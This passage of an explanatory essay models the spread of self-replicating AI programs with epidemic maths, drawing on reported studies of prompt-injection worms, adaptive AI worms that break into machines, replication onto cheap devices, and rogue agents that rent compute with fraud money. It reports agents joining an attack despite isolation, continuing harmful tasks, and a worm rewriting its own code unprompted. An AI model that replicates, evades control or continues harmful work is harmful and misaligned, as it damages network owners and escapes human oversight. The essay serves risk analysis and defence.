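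According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 1,200 agents in an incident at OpenAI communicated through a message board although they were meant to be isolated, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. No planted instruction is known to have started the incident. Wu and colleagues tested how readily agents continue harmful work that another agent has begun. The agents took harmful actions in 0 to 5 per cent of cases on ordinary tasks, but in 40 to 95 per cent when given an unfinished harmful task to continue. Agents that rarely start harmful behaviour may therefore still be highly susceptible to it, although the experiment did not test whether they would pass it on.

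Self-copying text can also work in a product people already use. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) reports a demonstration by Håkon Måløy in which Microsoft's Copilot copied hidden instructions from one Word document into another. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its own testing had found self-copying prompt injections. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied them into their own emails and files, but that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation. The company plans to train future models to resist them.

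None of these reports describes self-copying text causing an outbreak among agents in real use, possibly because too few people have connected agents to their messages. Miessler, in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, suggests that attackers may be waiting until more people do. If an infected agent's emails reach 20 people and the text succeeds with 40 per cent of the agents that read it, R0 reaches 1 when one recipient in eight has an agent that reads their email, and 2 when one in four does. As in the growing populations that worried Kermack and McKendrick, a later outbreak would have more hosts available and infect a larger share of them.

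## 2025 to 2026: AI programs that break into machines and copy themselves

Malicious text can spread only to AI agents that somebody is already running. An AI program could instead spread as Code Red did, by breaking into a machine and starting a copy of itself there. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built such a program and released it on a closed test network. Unlike Code Red, which could use only one flaw, this worm examines each machine and works out a way in.

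### Three filters

A machine is susceptible to such a worm if the worm can reach it over a network, enter it and run on it. The last condition hardly mattered for older worms. Slammer was 404 bytes long and could run on any machine it could enter. But a capable AI model takes up many gigabytes, and most computers don't have enough memory for it.

Suppose a worm can reach 500,000 computers, enter 40 per cent of them, and run on 10 per cent of those. Its pool of possible hosts is 20,000 machines. If it could run on every machine it can enter, the pool would be 200,000.

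The filters affect one another. A larger model is usually better at getting into machines but can run on fewer of them. Each machine the worm enters may also give it access to others and so enlarge the pool, as with NotPetya.

### One flaw or any flaw

Suppose there are ten flaws, each present on 5 per cent of machines independently of the others. A classic worm that uses one of them can enter 5 per cent of machines. An adaptive worm that can use any of them can enter every machine with at least one flaw. The chance that a machine has none is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60, so the adaptive worm can enter about 40 per cent of machines.

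In general, if each of n flaws is on a share p of machines, the exposed share is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Number of flaws the worm can use | Exposed, if each is on 1% of machines | Exposed, if each is on 5% of machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

Patching works less well against the adaptive worm. If every owner fixes the one flaw a classic worm uses, its pool falls to zero, but fixing one of the ten flaws the adaptive worm can use cuts its pool only from 40 to 37 per cent, even if every owner does it.

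Real flaws tend to occur together on the same machines, because an owner who has skipped one update has probably skipped others. In the extreme case, all ten flaws are on the same 5 per cent of machines, and the adaptive worm can enter no more machines than the classic one. The true share it can enter with ten such flaws is probably between 5 and 40 per cent.

Old flaws can also stay open for years. Pogorelec (2026), in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks*, reports that attackers mainly targeted routers and cameras, and were still trying a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers. Researchers keep publishing new flaws, and each one adds vulnerable machines to the pool until their owners patch them. The author of a classic worm has to write a new version to use a new flaw. Guan and colleagues tested their AI worm on three machines with flaws disclosed in April and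 May 2026, after its model's training had ended, and let it read public descriptions of those flaws. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

### From copying to breaking in

Researchers at Fudan University in China reported in 2025 that AI systems could copy themselves without human help. Guan and colleagues point out that early tests of this kind did not examine whether a program could spread by breaking into a variety of other machines.

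RepliBench, also from 2025, divides replication into smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power, copying a model onto it and keeping access to it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested seven leading models, and none could do every part. They did well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, but struggled to copy themselves onto it and keep their access.

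In 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, tested whether AI agents could break into a machine through a flaw in a web application, install a model there and start a copy that could do the same to the next machine. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent. Among open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B also succeeded in 33 per cent, while the much larger Qwen3.5-122B managed between 6 and 19 per cent. The smaller model also runs on a single GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Progress in small models can therefore enlarge the pool of hosts, because they can break into more machines and run on less powerful ones.

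The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that Claude and GPT installed Qwen instead of copying themselves, because they can't access their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The switch to Qwen lowers R0. If every copy has time to attack three machines, Claude would start an average of 2.4 copies of Qwen, but each of those would start only about one more, even at Qwen's best success rate of 33 per cent.

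Palisade also built a public simulator of how such a program might spread. According to the website Live in the Future, the simulator produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours under ideal conditions with Claude Opus 4.6, with the number of copies doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade presents this as an upper bound. The simulation seems to assume that every copy is as capable as Claude, which was not true in the tests.

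Live in the Future also lists what the tests left out. A program loose on the internet would have to find vulnerable machines, work out which were powerful enough, and get past detection systems that Palisade did not use. Every agent in the tests was told to break in and copy itself, so the results measure whether the agents could do it, not whether they would try without being told. That objection matters less for worms than for the fear that an AI might escape on its own, since a criminal would supply the worm's instructions.

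The rate of improvement is harder to dismiss. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, the expert Casanova-Mazet stresses that the success rate rose within 12 months from 6 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 33 per cent for OpenAI's.

### Seven days on 33 machines

Guan and colleagues published their test in June 2026. The test network had 33 virtual machines, which ran many versions of Linux and Windows and imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre GPU. Software around the model broke each attack into stages, kept a record of what had failed and handled routine steps such as installing a new copy of the worm.

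The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. Each time, they started the worm on a single machine and gave it no further help. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained full control of 23.1 machines (70 per cent of the network, though the paper gives 73.8 per cent) and started a working copy of itself on 20.4 (62 per cent). The longest chains had seven generations of copies.

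Only 44 per cent of entry attempts succeeded. When an attempt failed, the worm had usually found the right flaw but written faulty code to exploit it. It made up for these failures by trying again, often from a different copy.

On several occasions the worm also rewrote its own code after a failure, although nobody had told it to.

### Was the spread levelling off?

Guan and colleagues report that, on average, the worm spread at a roughly constant rate at first and slowed later, as fewer machines remained and most of those were difficult to break into. It took about five days to reach half the network. If that means half the machines had a copy, the worm added about 3.3 machines a day until then and about two a day afterwards.

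Growth had slowed but not stopped, and the success rate suggests that the worm was still short of its limit. To enter 23.1 machines per run with 44 per cent of attempts succeeding, it must have made about 52 attempts, or 1.6 for each of the 33 machines. If every machine were equally hard to enter, and the worm tried each one once and then retried those it had failed to enter, the first round would give about 14.5 successes and the second about eight more. That makes 22.7 successes from 51.5 attempts, almost exactly the actual result.

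So the results can be explained without assuming that there were machines the worm could never enter. A third round at the same rate would have added four or five machines. Success rates ranged from 34 to 72 per cent depending on the kind of flaw, so some machines were clearly harder to enter than others, and later rounds would probably have gone more slowly. But seven days was too short to show where the worm would have stopped.

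Growth was linear at first, although a replicator with plenty of hosts should grow exponentially. A likely reason is a shortage of computing power. All 15 runs shared 30 GPUs, so each run could make about ten requests to the model at once, however many copies it had made. Slammer similarly slowed when it ran short of bandwidth. A real worm that captured GPUs would add capacity as it spread, so it might start more slowly than the test runs did and later accelerate.

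The experiment could not show how large the pool of vulnerable machines would be on a real network, because the researchers had planted a flaw in every machine. Each machine could also reach every other, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm's 70 per cent success rate therefore applies only to vulnerable machines. If 40 per cent of a company's machines had a usable flaw, the worm would enter 28 per cent of all the company's machines at the same rate.

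Guan and colleagues' worm would also spread more slowly. Code Red lost a fraction of a second when it scanned an address with no vulnerable machine, but this worm makes hundreds of requests to its model for each target. On a network where most machines are secure, it would spend most of its time and computing power on failed attacks.

### Can defenders find the flaws first?

Defenders can use the same kind of program to search their own networks and fix the flaws it finds. Guan and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. Their results offer some indirect evidence that it would work, because the worm found flaws much more reliably than it exploited them. It identified the right flaw in 82 per cent of attempts and broke in on 44 per cent. An owner who ran the same program for a week would have learned of about 31 of the planted flaws, while the worm took over only 23 machines. Fixing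 those 31 in time would have left very few machines for the worm to enter.

The owner would also have received false alarms, because the model sometimes reported flaws that did not exist. Even after the model finds a real flaw, someone has to check that a patch works and doesn't break anything, then install it everywhere. For an old router or a cheap television box, there may be no patch and nobody to install one.

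Owners can also limit which machines a worm can reach. Guan and colleagues suggest dividing a network into small segments and checking every request for access, even those from inside the network. A worm could then use up the vulnerable machines in one segment without reaching the next, just as measles did not reach the Faroese villages that kept visitors out.

### Televisions and ovens as hosts

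If AI worms could run only on data-centre chips, the third filter would exclude nearly every machine in the world. But on 12 October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which concludes that small models may be months away from being able to copy themselves across household devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android television boxes.

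They bought 15 television boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each, at about $55 apiece. No single box could hold the model they wanted to run, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, so they split it across all 15. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one). At that speed, a 500-token reply would take over 20 minutes.

They also tested whether a model could set up another model on unfamiliar hardware, which is often difficult even for people. A 9-billion-parameter model succeeded on 8 of 9 hardware types. An ordinary worm runs only on the systems its author wrote it for, so this ability would widen the third filter.

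The test closest to a real outbreak used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. An AI program had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report. Small models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

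Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that when small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. This is the opposite of Brownlee's germ, which weakened over time. If each copy made two attempts, R0 would rise from 0.9 to about 1.7, enough to turn a dying outbreak into a growing one.

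### What the device study left out

The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the simplifications that Zhou and Freeman acknowledged. The eight machines had an open connection that required no login, so the test provides almost no evidence about the entry filter, and Zhou and Freeman call its results an upper bound. The machines were also too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server. The models it installed did not take over the spreading, so switching off that server would have stopped the copying.

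Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system project, objected that the researchers had engineered the experiment to succeed. Their software launched the AI programs and told them to spread. He is right that the study does not demonstrate a working replicator, and the researchers agree. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The researchers did show that the hardware of cheap devices does not rule one out.

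Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. Getting into devices that require a login would still be a problem.

Saxton ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap computer that controls his home. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, far faster than the 15 television boxes, but it issued a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of devices. A version with 4 billion parameters would not fit alongside the computer's normal work. A worm's author would face the same choice between a model that runs almost anywhere and one that is good enough to break into other machines.

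### How large and how fast

Attackers have already captured many such devices with ordinary malware. *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions Kimwolf, a botnet of more than two million devices, mostly television boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, two million boxes would run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. Together, those boxes would have roughly the computing power of 40 H100 chips, which are common data-centre GPUs.

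The actual number of copies may be lower. The 15 boxes in the experiment were on one local network, but most homes have only one or two boxes. Boxes in different homes would have to exchange data over the internet for every token, which would slow the model further.

Other attackers are using the same hosts. ThreatRoundup's *GreedyRat Turns Cheap Android TV Boxes Into a Bandwidth Black Market* (2026) describes a botnet with more than 450,000 active devices on a single account in September 2026. At least some boxes received the malware through the manufacturer's software update. Whoever controls such a botnet could install an AI model on it without breaking into anything.

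An AI replicator on these devices would spread slowly. Stanciuc reports that each copy takes a day or more, and Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days, the replicator would take about two months to grow from one device to two million, even if it never ran short of hosts.

Slow spread gives defenders a large advantage because it leaves them more time to patch devices. The table applies the formula from the section on Slammer to a pool of two million devices, with one infected at the start and a doubling time of three days. The first row uses the pace at which owners patched Microsoft's Exchange software in 2021, and the second uses the pace of patching after Code Red.

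| Time for owners to secure half the devices | Devices infected in the end |
|---|---|
| 4 days | About 4 |
| 16 days | About 200 |
| 30 days | About 20,000 |
| 90 days | About 1.1 million |
| 1 year | About 1.8 million |

A worm this slow would barely spread through ordinary software that gets regular updates, but it could still infect most television boxes that never receive one.

The table assumes that owners start securing devices at the first infection and close every entry point the worm could use. If nobody noticed the outbreak for 30 days, the worm would have infected about 1,000 devices by then. At the pace in the second row, the final total would be about 144,000 instead of 200.

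Internet providers may be able to act sooner than owners. Stanciuc notes that providers could detect the large files the replicator would send between devices that don't normally communicate, and could then quarantine the customers concerned.

### Are large models too bulky to copy unnoticed?

A common objection to self-copying AI is the size of the files. A model with 26 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, is about 13 gigabytes, some 32 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Sending it over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take almost an hour and a half.

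The objection is strong for the largest models. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At the same compression, a model with 5 trillion would take up 2.5 terabytes and need more than 11 days to send from that home connection, or over five hours at a gigabit a second. Very few machines could run it. *Personality self-replicators*, an online essay from 2026, adds that some AI companies have begun to protect their weights against theft.

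The objection is weaker for open-weight models. Zhou and Freeman point out that an AI worm could download its weights again from a public website instead of carrying them. This might look like any other large download to an internet provider. The website's operator could remove the file, but many other copies of a popular model exist.

Guan and colleagues' design copies the model only to machines with a powerful GPU. The others receive a much smaller program that sends queries to one of those machines and carries out the instructions it gets back. An old office computer or a smart camera can therefore serve as a host even though it could never run the model. In the example of a million computers, this would raise the number of possible hosts from 20,000 towards 200,000.

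The supply of strong machines still matters. In the experiment, each GPU could handle only three to six requests at once, so a worm with thousands of weak hosts and few strong ones would spread slowly. Guan and colleagues estimate that buyers worldwide received 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over four years, and that most of these could run their model. Nobody knows how many are on networks that a worm could enter.

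The worm's dependence on strong machines also gives defenders a target. If they disabled every machine that runs the model, the other infected machines would have nowhere to send their queries. Guan and colleagues write that disabling any subset of the infected hosts would not neutralize the worm, but that can't be true of this subset. The strong machines should also be easier to find than the weak ones, because they receive steady traffic from many others and do a lot of unexplained computation.

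The main experiment did not test whether the worm could acquire the computing power to run its own model, since it had access to shared GPUs outside the network from the start. In a separate test, the researchers gave the worm administrator passwords for five GPU machines. In 22 of 32 attempts, it got its model running and launched a copy of itself that used that model. Installing the small program alone worked in 30 of 32. The worm did not break into GPU machines and then rely on them to spread further in either experiment. Palisade's agents did break into a machine, run a model on it and attack the next one from there. Each copy ran its own model, though, so the tests did not show whether a few powerful machines could run the model for many weaker ones.

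### Renting computing power

An AI program could rent machines instead of breaking into them. METR described this possibility in 2024 in its rogue replication threat model, in which AI agents outside human control make money, for example through fraud, and buy computing power to run more copies.

The growth of such a program depends on whether a copy earns more than it costs to run, and the ratio of earnings to running costs plays a part similar to that of R. Growth no longer depends on a susceptible pool of vulnerable machines, so patching every computer in the world would not stop the program.

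Suppose one copy costs $50 a day to run and starting another costs $100 (both prices are invented). If each copy makes $60 a day, it needs ten days to pay for a new one, and the number of copies doubles about once a week. If each makes $150 a day, it can pay for a new copy every day. If each makes less than $50 a day, the copies can't cover their costs, and their number falls.

Something like depletion can still occur if all the copies run the same kind of fraud, because they compete for the same victims and each copy earns less as their number grows. If the fraud can bring in $1 million a day in total, at most 20,000 copies can cover their costs. That is a tiny fraction of the number of GPUs that Guan and colleagues count, so in this example money would run out long before chips did. Rental companies could stop the program earlier by checking customers' identities, and banks could do so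 by freezing its payments.

The evidence since 2024 supports parts of this model. RepliBench found that leading AI models were best at obtaining computing power and worse at copying themselves onto it and keeping access. Palisade's later results suggest that copying, at least, has become easier.

*Personality self-replicators* describes an easier route, which programs like OpenClaw make possible. Instructions and stored memories distinguish one of these agents from another, and they take up very little space. The agent could copy those files to a rented server and have the new copy use a model that some company already offers over the internet, so it would never have to move any model weights. The essay mentions Moltbunker, a project that offered agents somewhere to run beyond any one person's control. It was probably a cryptocurrency scam, but the essay calls it plausible that somebody will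 build a working version within about a year.

A copy of this kind depends on the company that supplies the model. The company can close the account, or thousands of accounts at once if it recognises the pattern. Copies that run an open-weight model on rented machines avoid this dependence, but they need more expensive hardware.

### When a few copies are enough

In the estimates for WannaCry, each infected machine adds about the same amount of harm. The harm from an AI program depends much more on what each copy does.

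Two million television boxes have about as much computing power as 40 H100 chips, which would fill five servers of eight chips each. Those five servers could do as much reasoning work as the whole botnet, such as writing fraudulent messages or searching for flaws. They would probably do it better, because they could run a larger and more capable model. The boxes would be far more useful for flooding a website with traffic, because they have two million internet connections.

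For some kinds of harm, one copy in the right place is enough. Suppose one computer in a million holds a company's most valuable secret. A worm that infects machines at random would have to infect half a million to have an even chance of finding it. A program that can choose its targets might need to pass through only five machines. If 44 per cent of its attempts succeed and it can keep trying, getting through all five takes about 11 attempts on average. The program would do all its damage before depletion had any effect, and it would cause little of the unusual traffic that reveals a mass outbreak. Guan and colleagues suggest that states could use adaptive worms in this way to gain lasting access to selected targets.

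The number of copies left after a clean-up can also be a poor measure of the danger. Surviving copies of Guan and colleagues' worm can break back into cleaned machines if the flaws are still there. If the number of copies doubled every three days, one survivor could become about 1,000 copies in a month.
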